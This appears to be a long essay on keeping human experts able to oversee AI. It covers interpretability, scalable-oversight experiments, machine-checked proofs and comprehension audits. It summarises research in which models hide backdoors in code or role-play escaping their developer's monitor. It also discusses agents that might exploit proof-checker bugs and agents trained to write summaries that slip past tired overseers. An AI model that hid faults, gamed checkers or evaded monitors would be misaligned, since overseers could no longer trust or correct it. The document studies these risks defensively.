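The simplest models are easy to read. For example, a linear regression that predicts lung cancer from age and smoking has one number for each factor, showing how much that factor matters. Larger models are harder to read. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. He expected this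 trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be clear but would increasingly differ from ours.

The evidence for the rise comes mainly from image classifiers. The final fall was a guess, though the chess results give it some support. If Olah is right, extraction is easiest around human level, where experts already know most of what can be extracted. The best opportunity would come slightly above that level, when a model has learned something new but its concepts are still close enough to familiar ones for people to learn them.

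Hubinger thinks the final fall in Olah's picture would occur only because the overseer is an unaided human. If AI helped the overseer, interpretability might keep improving, or at least plateau at a high level. AI assistants could, for example, examine far more of a network than people have time to and report anything suspicious.

This is a good reply if the aim is to audit a model, but it does less for a safeguard that depends on what experts know. A radiologist who can follow an explanation only while AI assistants interpret it for her does not understand the domain, and she has to trust the assistants as well as the model. The assistants could instead teach her until she no longer needs them, but then her capacity to learn becomes the limit again.

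Olah hoped that researchers could eventually translate a whole network into code that people can understand, though he accepted that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. Nobody knows every line, but the kernel's developers divide the work, and a medical profession could divide up a model's knowledge in the same way. That would work well if each diagnosis depended on only one or two parts, but if a typical diagnosis combined hundreds, each specialist would see only a small piece of the reasoning.

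### How much researchers have found inside a language model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a combination of neurons that represents one concept, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers find features with a technique called a sparse autoencoder and use another AI system to work out what each one means. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be at most 3 percent of the total.

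That percentage is a count of concepts. The share of the model's behavior that anyone could explain was probably much smaller, because that also requires knowing how concepts combine into steps of reasoning, which researchers call circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" concept activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, but researchers had traced only a small number, by hand.

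For teaching radiologists, low coverage may matter less than it seems, because they don't need a model's concepts of music and a few thousand concepts about lungs might be enough. But finding a feature is only the first step in extraction. Unlike the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, which people already knew, new concepts may be hard to put into words, as AlphaZero's were, and many may fail a test of teachability, as most of AlphaZero's candidates did.

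Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Diagnosing a model is also easier than teaching people what it knows. In an Anthropic exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams identified it, some with interpretability tools. They could do this without understanding most of what the model had learned. Interpretability could therefore become reliable for diagnosis while experts continue to fall behind what models know.

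### Reviewing only the familiar part

If only some of a model's knowledge can be extracted, a radiologist can still check the findings that depend on what she knows. Suppose half of the findings depend on familiar signs, and she judges these with the same hit rate of 70 percent and false alarm rate of 2 percent as before. The other half depend on signs that nobody has extracted, and she accepts all of those findings. Her overall rates fall to 35 percent and 1 percent. If the model is wrong on 10 percent of each kind, her review reduces the error rate to 7.4 percent, compared with 4.8 percent when she could judge every finding. If the unfamiliar share grows to 80 percent, the error rate falls only to 9.0 percent.

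Her break-even point stays at 2.8 percent because her hit rate and false alarm rate fall in proportion. She still does some good, but less each year.

If half of the findings were unfamiliar to her and she rejected a fifth of those at random, the error rate would rise from 10 to 15.4 percent. Accepting them all would lead to fewer errors, though it may feel irresponsible. A second review would be better than either, if the hospital had one that did not depend on the missing knowledge. She would also have to recognize which findings she didn't understand, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes people bad at this.

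### Oversight as a contest between models

A model that reads scans makes honest mistakes, but a more general system might try to get bad work past its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the overseer's chances depend on the difference in capability. Language models played both sides in four games. The overseer was called the Guard, and its opponent the Houdini. The measure was the Elo scale from chess, on which a Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

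1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

Each model had separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, plus a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues then modeled how skill at a game depends on general ability. Below some minimum, a little more ability makes no difference because the model cannot play at all. Above it, the model's rating rises in a straight line until more ability stops helping, as with two players who have both mastered tic-tac-toe. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game before turning to oversight.

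The four oversight games were:

- **Mafia:** five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify a secret killer among them by discussion and voting.
- **Debate:** a judge, who is the Guard, decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** the Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

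In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. Wargames showed a similar pattern. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers gained more. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to produce a working backdoor, not because they were better at hiding one.

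When the gap is large, a chain of overseers may do better than one. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger model, which is then trusted to check a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a game gives the Guard a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the system to be overseen is 500 points more capable than the Guard. A single Guard is then 300 points behind, which the formula converts to a 15 percent chance. With two steps of 250 points, each Guard is only 50 points behind and has a 43 percent chance, so the overall chance is 18 percent. With three steps, each Guard has a 55 percent chance, but the overall chance falls to 16 percent.

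Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. For a system 400 points more capable than the original overseer, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

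These percentages are a poor guide to how often oversight would fail in practice. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The calculations for chains also assume that each step is independent and that the lines fitted to existing models continue for stronger ones. The comparison between games is more useful, because the same increase in ability had very different effects depending on the task.

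If failure at any step were permanent, even good odds of success would not preserve control for long. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last on average if developers had to repeat the whole process regularly. With a 5 percent chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after 14 rounds. Most hospital errors are different, since a radiologist who misses a tumor can still check the next scan.

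No people played as Guards. Developers can replace a Guard with a stronger model, while a human expert such as a radiologist has a general ability that stays about the same. Extraction could still make her better at a particular kind of oversight. If she were 300 points behind and the lessons gained her 100, her chance of success would rise from 15 to 24 percent. A further 100-point improvement in the model would cancel this gain, and she would need new lessons to recover it. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and extra ability helps the overseer more than the system under review.

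## Checking results without understanding them

An overseer has the greatest advantage when an answer is much easier to check than to find. If a model factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm the result, even if nobody knows how the model found the factors. A perfect check has a hit rate of 100 percent and a false alarm rate of zero, so it leaves no errors, and it remains perfect as the model improves.

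This is the basis of the main alternative to the safeguard, which is for developers to work on reliable checks that need few resources instead of teaching experts what models know. On this view, a profession that no longer understood its subject would have lost something valuable, but it could still catch the model's errors. Mathematics is the best place to test this view, because computers can check proofs and AI systems produced a great many of them in 2026.

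### How a computer checks a proof

A proof starts from a few basic assumptions, called axioms, and derives each new statement from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Proofs written for people skip steps that seem obvious. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step, down to the axioms. One step might derive "18 is even" from "every multiple of 6 is even" and "18 is a multiple of 6". A program can confirm that this step follows a permitted rule just by comparing patterns of symbols.

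Lean is the program that mathematicians use most to check proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel, a small component, accepts every step. A professor, a student or an AI system can write the proof and find it by any method. A reader has to trust only the kernel and the statement being proved. This is better than relying on an expert's reputation, because the kernel checks the theorem itself.

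A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they wanted, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. Mathematicians can run a proof through several of the 36 checkers that now exist, hoping that no two share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

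Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most research. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now write the proofs, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

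### Two old theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to close. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

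The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, which specialists had known for three decades. The formal version made the result more certain but didn't require anyone to understand anything new.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case, because no single person had checked the whole proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat its history as an opportunity to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

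Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents, directed by its staff, turned this literature into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Walter's 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49), according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The theorem is still true, as Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) points out, so the classification still holds.

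This supports the rival view, because a program with no understanding of groups rejected the mistaken step in Walter's paper. Some of the best group theorists in the world had read the paper, and the mistake apparently went uncorrected for 40 years.

But a checker does not repair the proofs it rejects. 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom worked out the repair with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on Solomon's 1976 work. Both had helped write the 350-page overview of the classification that Scientific American described in 2015. The agents might have found another repair without them, but the project did not test this. Lyons and Solomon learned the subject long before machines could do any of it, like the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described.

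### Simplifying a proof after a machine has found it

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of *n* yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2*ⁿ* attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind. Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that the new algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). This refutes the hypothesis because the divisor √log *n* keeps growing as *n* does, although it grows very slowly and is only about 3.7 for a million choices.

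The refutation came with a Lean proof, whereas in June *Respect the P v NP Problem* had complained that no AI would produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact in this field. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the refutation on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, as it happened, and Fortnow noted that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. A follow-up post on November 1 discussed the consequences on the stated assumption that the new proofs were correct.

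People therefore used the result before most of them understood it, which is reasonable when there is a formal proof. But many theorems showing that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. The Lean proof does not show which of those problems are still hard, and someone who understands why the hypothesis fails can make a better guess.

Sometimes the human authors mostly simplify the AI's ideas. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It was the first deterministic algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and finding one had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own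 part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Extracting knowledge was unusually convenient here because the researchers had a complete argument. They did not have to look inside the model, and they could check whether each simplification was still correct. Schut and colleagues had neither advantage when they studied AlphaZero's concepts.

Another OpenAI result from October 2026, in number theory, was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have since unpacked this proof too. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so the people who unpacked it were unusually well prepared.

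A simpler proof can also be better than the original. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes looking for an easier proof after an AI solved their open problem with a very complicated argument. The new proof was two pages long, short enough to keep in one's head, and proved something slightly stronger. It also resembled the researcher's earlier proofs, which probably made it easier to remember.

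These successes may make the situation look better than it is, since people write about the proofs they managed to simplify. According to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), most of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard to read even for experts. Henry Yuen, whose open problem was among those solved, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but would need time to digest it.

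### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that a function encoding the prime numbers equals zero only on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification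 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) noted after the certification that nobody had yet understood it. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Williams, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), expects mathematicians to spend months looking for insights in the code. The code is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains new ideas.

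Williams also describes a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI for other people to read. Mathematicians received it months before Alpöge's announcement, but they are still working through it and aren't yet certain it is correct. They are already certain of the proof Alpöge announced, even though they can't explain it.

This result is close to ideal for oversight, because the error to guard against was a false proof and the checkers ruled that out. Mathematicians can also use the theorem immediately, since they had already worked out its consequences in hundreds of papers and books.

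Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis. Mathematicians wanted a proof for the new understanding it would bring, and they still lack that understanding. Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that Lean proofs people cannot follow lose much of the insight that proofs usually provide. Anthropic thinks that a formal proof should not replace a readable one, but concedes that formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with what AI produces.

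A checker also can't identify which theorems deserve attention. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and someone has to decide which to study, teach and build on. Choosing what to formalize also takes judgment. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly run rush to formalize everything would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

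### Whether the statement says what people meant

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader. The version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

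That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the conditions. The theorem would then be trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof that did not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

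Even reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it.

This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were so loose that it covered any group, every simple group would be on the list, and the theorem would be easy to prove but would no longer classify anything. Only someone who knows what the group should be can rule this out by reading the definition.

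A proof can also come with Lean code that proves something else. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proved a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

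The Riemann proof avoided these problems. The statement was already in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users have built and reviewed, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Two independent programs confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. The check therefore depended on a small and manageable amount of human understanding, since experts had to know what the hypothesis means but not why it is true.

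### Narrow guarantees for software

Software is the most obvious place to use proofs outside mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's account, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with the core of the seL4 operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

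For one library, written for a type of processor called RISC-V, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some inputs. But the guarantee does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or failures other than memory errors.

Suppose a hospital uses a software library to convert scans from one format to another, and a proof shows that the library never crashes. The library could still swap left and right, so that a tumor in the right lung appears in the left. The proof would be correct, but a surgeon could operate on the wrong side. A programmer could also require a proof that the library never swaps sides, but only after someone had thought of that error.

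The checker's perfect hit rate applies only to violations of the property that people wrote down. If half of a program's dangerous faults don't violate that property, the check catches at most half of the dangerous faults. Adding properties would raise that share, but deciding what to add requires knowing how the software will be used and what would hurt the people who depend on it.

### Where there is no cheap check

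Most of a radiologist's work cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof, because "this spot is cancer" does not follow from any axioms. A formal proof could show that the hospital's computer performs the model's calculation correctly, but the calculation might still give the wrong answer about the patient. A biopsy can usually settle whether the spot is cancer, but the hospital wants the model's help in deciding who needs one.

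Some checks are easy but come too late to act on. Anyone can measure where a hurricane came ashore, but by then people have already evacuated or stayed. A good record on such checks may justify relying on the model, but the checks can't catch an individual wrong forecast in time.

Policy advice may be impossible to check, even after the fact. If a model advises a government that higher sick pay will reduce hospital admissions, the effect may take years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. People may also disagree about how much an avoided admission is worth. Research judgment is similarly hard to check. Epoch AI's staff had to grade models' research plans by hand, using standards they had learned from doing such work themselves.

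| Task | Check that doesn't require understanding the solution | What overseers still need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | The statement and its definitions |
| Writing software | Proofs of stated properties | How people will use the program, and which other failures matter |
| Forecasting a hurricane | The storm's actual path, a few days later | When to doubt a forecast before the storm arrives |
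| Reading a scan | A biopsy, or years of follow-up | Lungs and tumors |
| Choosing a policy | Often none | Likely effects, and whose interests they touch |

The rival view is therefore right about proofs. A mathematician who checks the statement carefully and runs several checkers gains almost no extra protection against error by understanding the argument. Mathematicians still have good reasons to want that understanding, because they enjoy it and it helps them choose problems and invent methods. In software, proofs can take over much of the checking, but people must still decide what the proofs should cover. In diagnosis, policy and research judgment, the people who approve a result must be able to judge it on its merits, so the argument for preserving their understanding still applies.

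Mathematics is also where extraction has gone best. Even an ugly proof gives every reason for its conclusion, and people can shorten it and check that it still works. A model that reads scans produces no such document, so radiologists will find it much harder to extract its knowledge, though they need that knowledge more than mathematicians do.

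## Testing and maintaining human understanding inside organisations

An organization that relies on people to judge a model's work has to give them time to stay competent and check whether they still are. This is most urgent at AI companies, where models write most of the code and the people who approve it can no longer read it all.

### More code than anyone can read

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus for its stock market listing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution.

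Suppose an engineer read all the code she was responsible for in 2024, and she is now responsible for 45 times as much. If she reads at the same speed for the same number of hours, she covers about 2 percent of it. She may have more time to read, since she writes less. But even if she used to read for one hour in eight and now reads all day, she covers only 8/45 of the code, or about 18 percent.

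The amount of code is a crude measure of work, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, which would let the engineer read one line in eight. The jump from eight to 45 is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that output had risen only about fourfold.

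Some staff at AI companies say they have lost track of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first one wrote, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are only a few accounts, and people who feel they understand the code have less reason to post about it.

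Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI, and the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

Most changes still got a human review. Where there was no trace of AI, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of accepted changes, the same as before. The share was typically 8 points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap disappears when weighting projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. The share fell sharply among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half to less than 30 percent.

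Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The rate fell to 46 percent of its early-2024 level for changes without traces of AI, and to 36 percent for changes with them. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and each line gets 36 to 46 percent as many comments, the total number of comments has changed little compared with the amount of code. This calculation is rough because the figures describe different groups of contributors, but the result is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code. Comments per line could also have fallen because the code was better or because an AI reviewer had already corrected it.

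Willison (2026) defines cognitive debt, a term used by programmers, as losing a robust mental model of what one's software does and how it works. He also passes on the developer Geoffrey Litt's advice that people should understand code well enough to keep taking part in the work. That may require much less than reading every line, but a company would need some way to tell whether its staff understand the code that well.

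### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies test this by examining the people instead of the code. A comprehension audit would go as follows:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge of the field join the company for several months, with access to its code, plans and records.
2. They choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work for which some person or team is responsible, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, for example that a team's output has tripled while review comments per line have fallen.
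3. They study the work before telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. They question the team for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or to come up with answers. For each important question, at least one person must know the answer, and must have known it when the team approved the work.
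5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the team can appeal.
6. After a failure, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

The company may not punish individuals for a failure, because people who feared for their jobs would hide what they didn't know.

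How much the team has to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behavior of the software, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behavior |

In the "limited" tier, staff don't have to know more than the AI industry as a whole knows about how trained models work. Without this exemption every team would fail, but it also excuses staff from knowing what extraction is meant to teach them. Suppose Claude recommends a new training recipe because of a pattern it has learned from thousands of experiments. The team could pass by explaining how the recipe works, what else they considered and how they tested it, without knowing why it produces a better model. If researchers extracted the pattern and taught it to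 people in the field, it would become part of what the industry knows, and auditors could then expect the team to know it.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with a fictional audit of software that runs many training experiments and passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens if an experiment stops early, he says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished model could rank first. The team doesn't know whether this has ever happened, and it fails the audit, even though somebody had reviewed every change to the code.

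In a second fictional case, an engineer reruns a test after getting a strange result, wrongly concludes that the problem is under control, and still passes the audit. The auditors treat his mistake as an error of judgment and recommend more rigor, because he noticed the anomaly, considered three causes and could discuss the flaw in his reasoning. A pass therefore shows that people can explain their work, which they must be able to do to catch a model's errors, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch.

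The rarer a failure of understanding is, the more random audits a company needs to find one. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one such case. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. If only one contribution in 1,000 is poorly understood, it would need almost 700 to have even odds of finding it. Audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding but would probably miss an isolated gap, however dangerous, unless a warning sign led the auditors to it.

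Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot of at least 22 audits, in which two auditors would grade separately to see whether they agree. If everyone passed, the result would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy.

### A minimum level of understanding

An audit needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this standard the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, defined as the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. The person must be able to:

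- find faults in an output that looks plausible;
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure;
- recognize when a case is beyond what the system or the person can handle, and pass it on.

Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. A radiologist who notices that a finding contradicts last year's scan still has to work out which of the two is misleading.

Lin and colleagues would set the threshold below full professional skill. Programmers would need to know what must always be true of a program and how it could fail, but would not need to remember a language's exact syntax. Doctors would need to be able to list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and spot contradictions in a record, but would not need to diagnose every patient without AI. An organization could test this by planting bugs in a program or errors in a patient's chart and asking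 people to find them without AI.

Some of the skills this approach would let lapse may be needed to maintain the ones it keeps. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study seemed to learn to diagnose errors by making and fixing their own, so a programmer who never writes code may not stay good at finding faults in it.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold instead of declining steadily. While the system works normally, it makes up for whatever its users don't know, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens that the users can't deal with. This explains why a loss might come to light suddenly, but the paper offers no measurements showing that the ability itself collapses.

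Oversight can stop being useful at a definite point even if skill declines slowly. If a model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a radiologist rejects 2 percent of its correct findings, the break-even formula implies that her review helps only if she catches more than 38 percent of the model's errors. If the share she catches fell gradually from 70 percent to 30, her review would become less useful and eventually do harm, even though no single month showed a sharp drop. The required minimum also rises as the model improves, so a hospital needs to keep updating its threshold.

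### Agents that wear out their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." A person supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and a long stream of intermediate results, usually while doing their own work. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, people stop reading them and approve by habit, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also search for and weigh evidence less often, so their judgment gets less practice.

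Overseers' fatigue may also make the agent worse. Developers often use people's approval to train models or measure their success. If tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favor agents that write summaries that way, which makes it harder for the next overseer to notice a problem. This could happen even if no developer intended it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred.

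Some of their remedies concern the design of the agent, such as asking people to record their own view before they see its recommendation. Others are for the organization that uses it:

- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- rotating them between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task;
- planting known errors in the agent's output, and giving anyone who misses them a break, a different task or more training;
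- enforcing breaks and sharing long periods of oversight among several people;
- removing targets that reward speed, and not letting people review work whose approval benefits them.

Planted errors come closest to measuring oversight capacity. If a hospital slipped 50 wrong findings into the AI model's output that a radiologist reviewed over a year, and she rejected 30, she would have caught 60 percent of them. The hospital would also have to count her false alarms and make sure that no planted error ever reached a patient. A good score could still be misleading if the planted errors were easier to spot than the model's own.

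Organizations could also monitor how long people spend on each review. A sharp fall in that time with no change in approvals would suggest that they had stopped reading. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may start changing their behavior to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times her can leave a page open without reading it.

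The paper by Mitchell and colleagues answers three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to judge its results, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This argument is only partly convincing, because much of their evidence about agents is people's reports of their own experience, and nobody has followed overseers for long enough to know whether they adapt. In addition, the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss after using AI.

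Better explanations and records of what the agent did may not be enough to solve the problem, contrary to the second view. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but people need judgment to use an explanation, and using agents may weaken that judgment. An interface also can't help someone whose employer gives her too many cases.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that organizations are relying on human overseers now, and that nobody has shown that oversight will become unnecessary. Some people expect it to once developers can reliably make AI systems do what people want. If developers try to do this by training models on human approval, the result will also depend on how carefully the people giving approval were paying attention.

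Whether overseeing an AI system erodes people's skill probably depends on how they do it. Casner's pilot study suggests that following an automated system closely may preserve some skill, but approving an agent's requests without thinking probably does not. If so, giving people fewer cases and more time for each could help as much as taking AI away.

### Practice, rotation and licensing

Rotation, unaided tests and working without AI serve different purposes. Working without AI maintains a skill, but organisations need tests to know whether people are practising enough and who has lost the skill. Taking a test once a year won't restore a lost skill. Rotation is a way to schedule practice, and it also gives people a rest from supervising.

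The nuclear industry combines regular work with tests. In the United States, reactor operators need a federal license, and to keep it active they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the control room each quarter. They also take an operating test every year and a written examination about every two years. Operators who miss the required shifts must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

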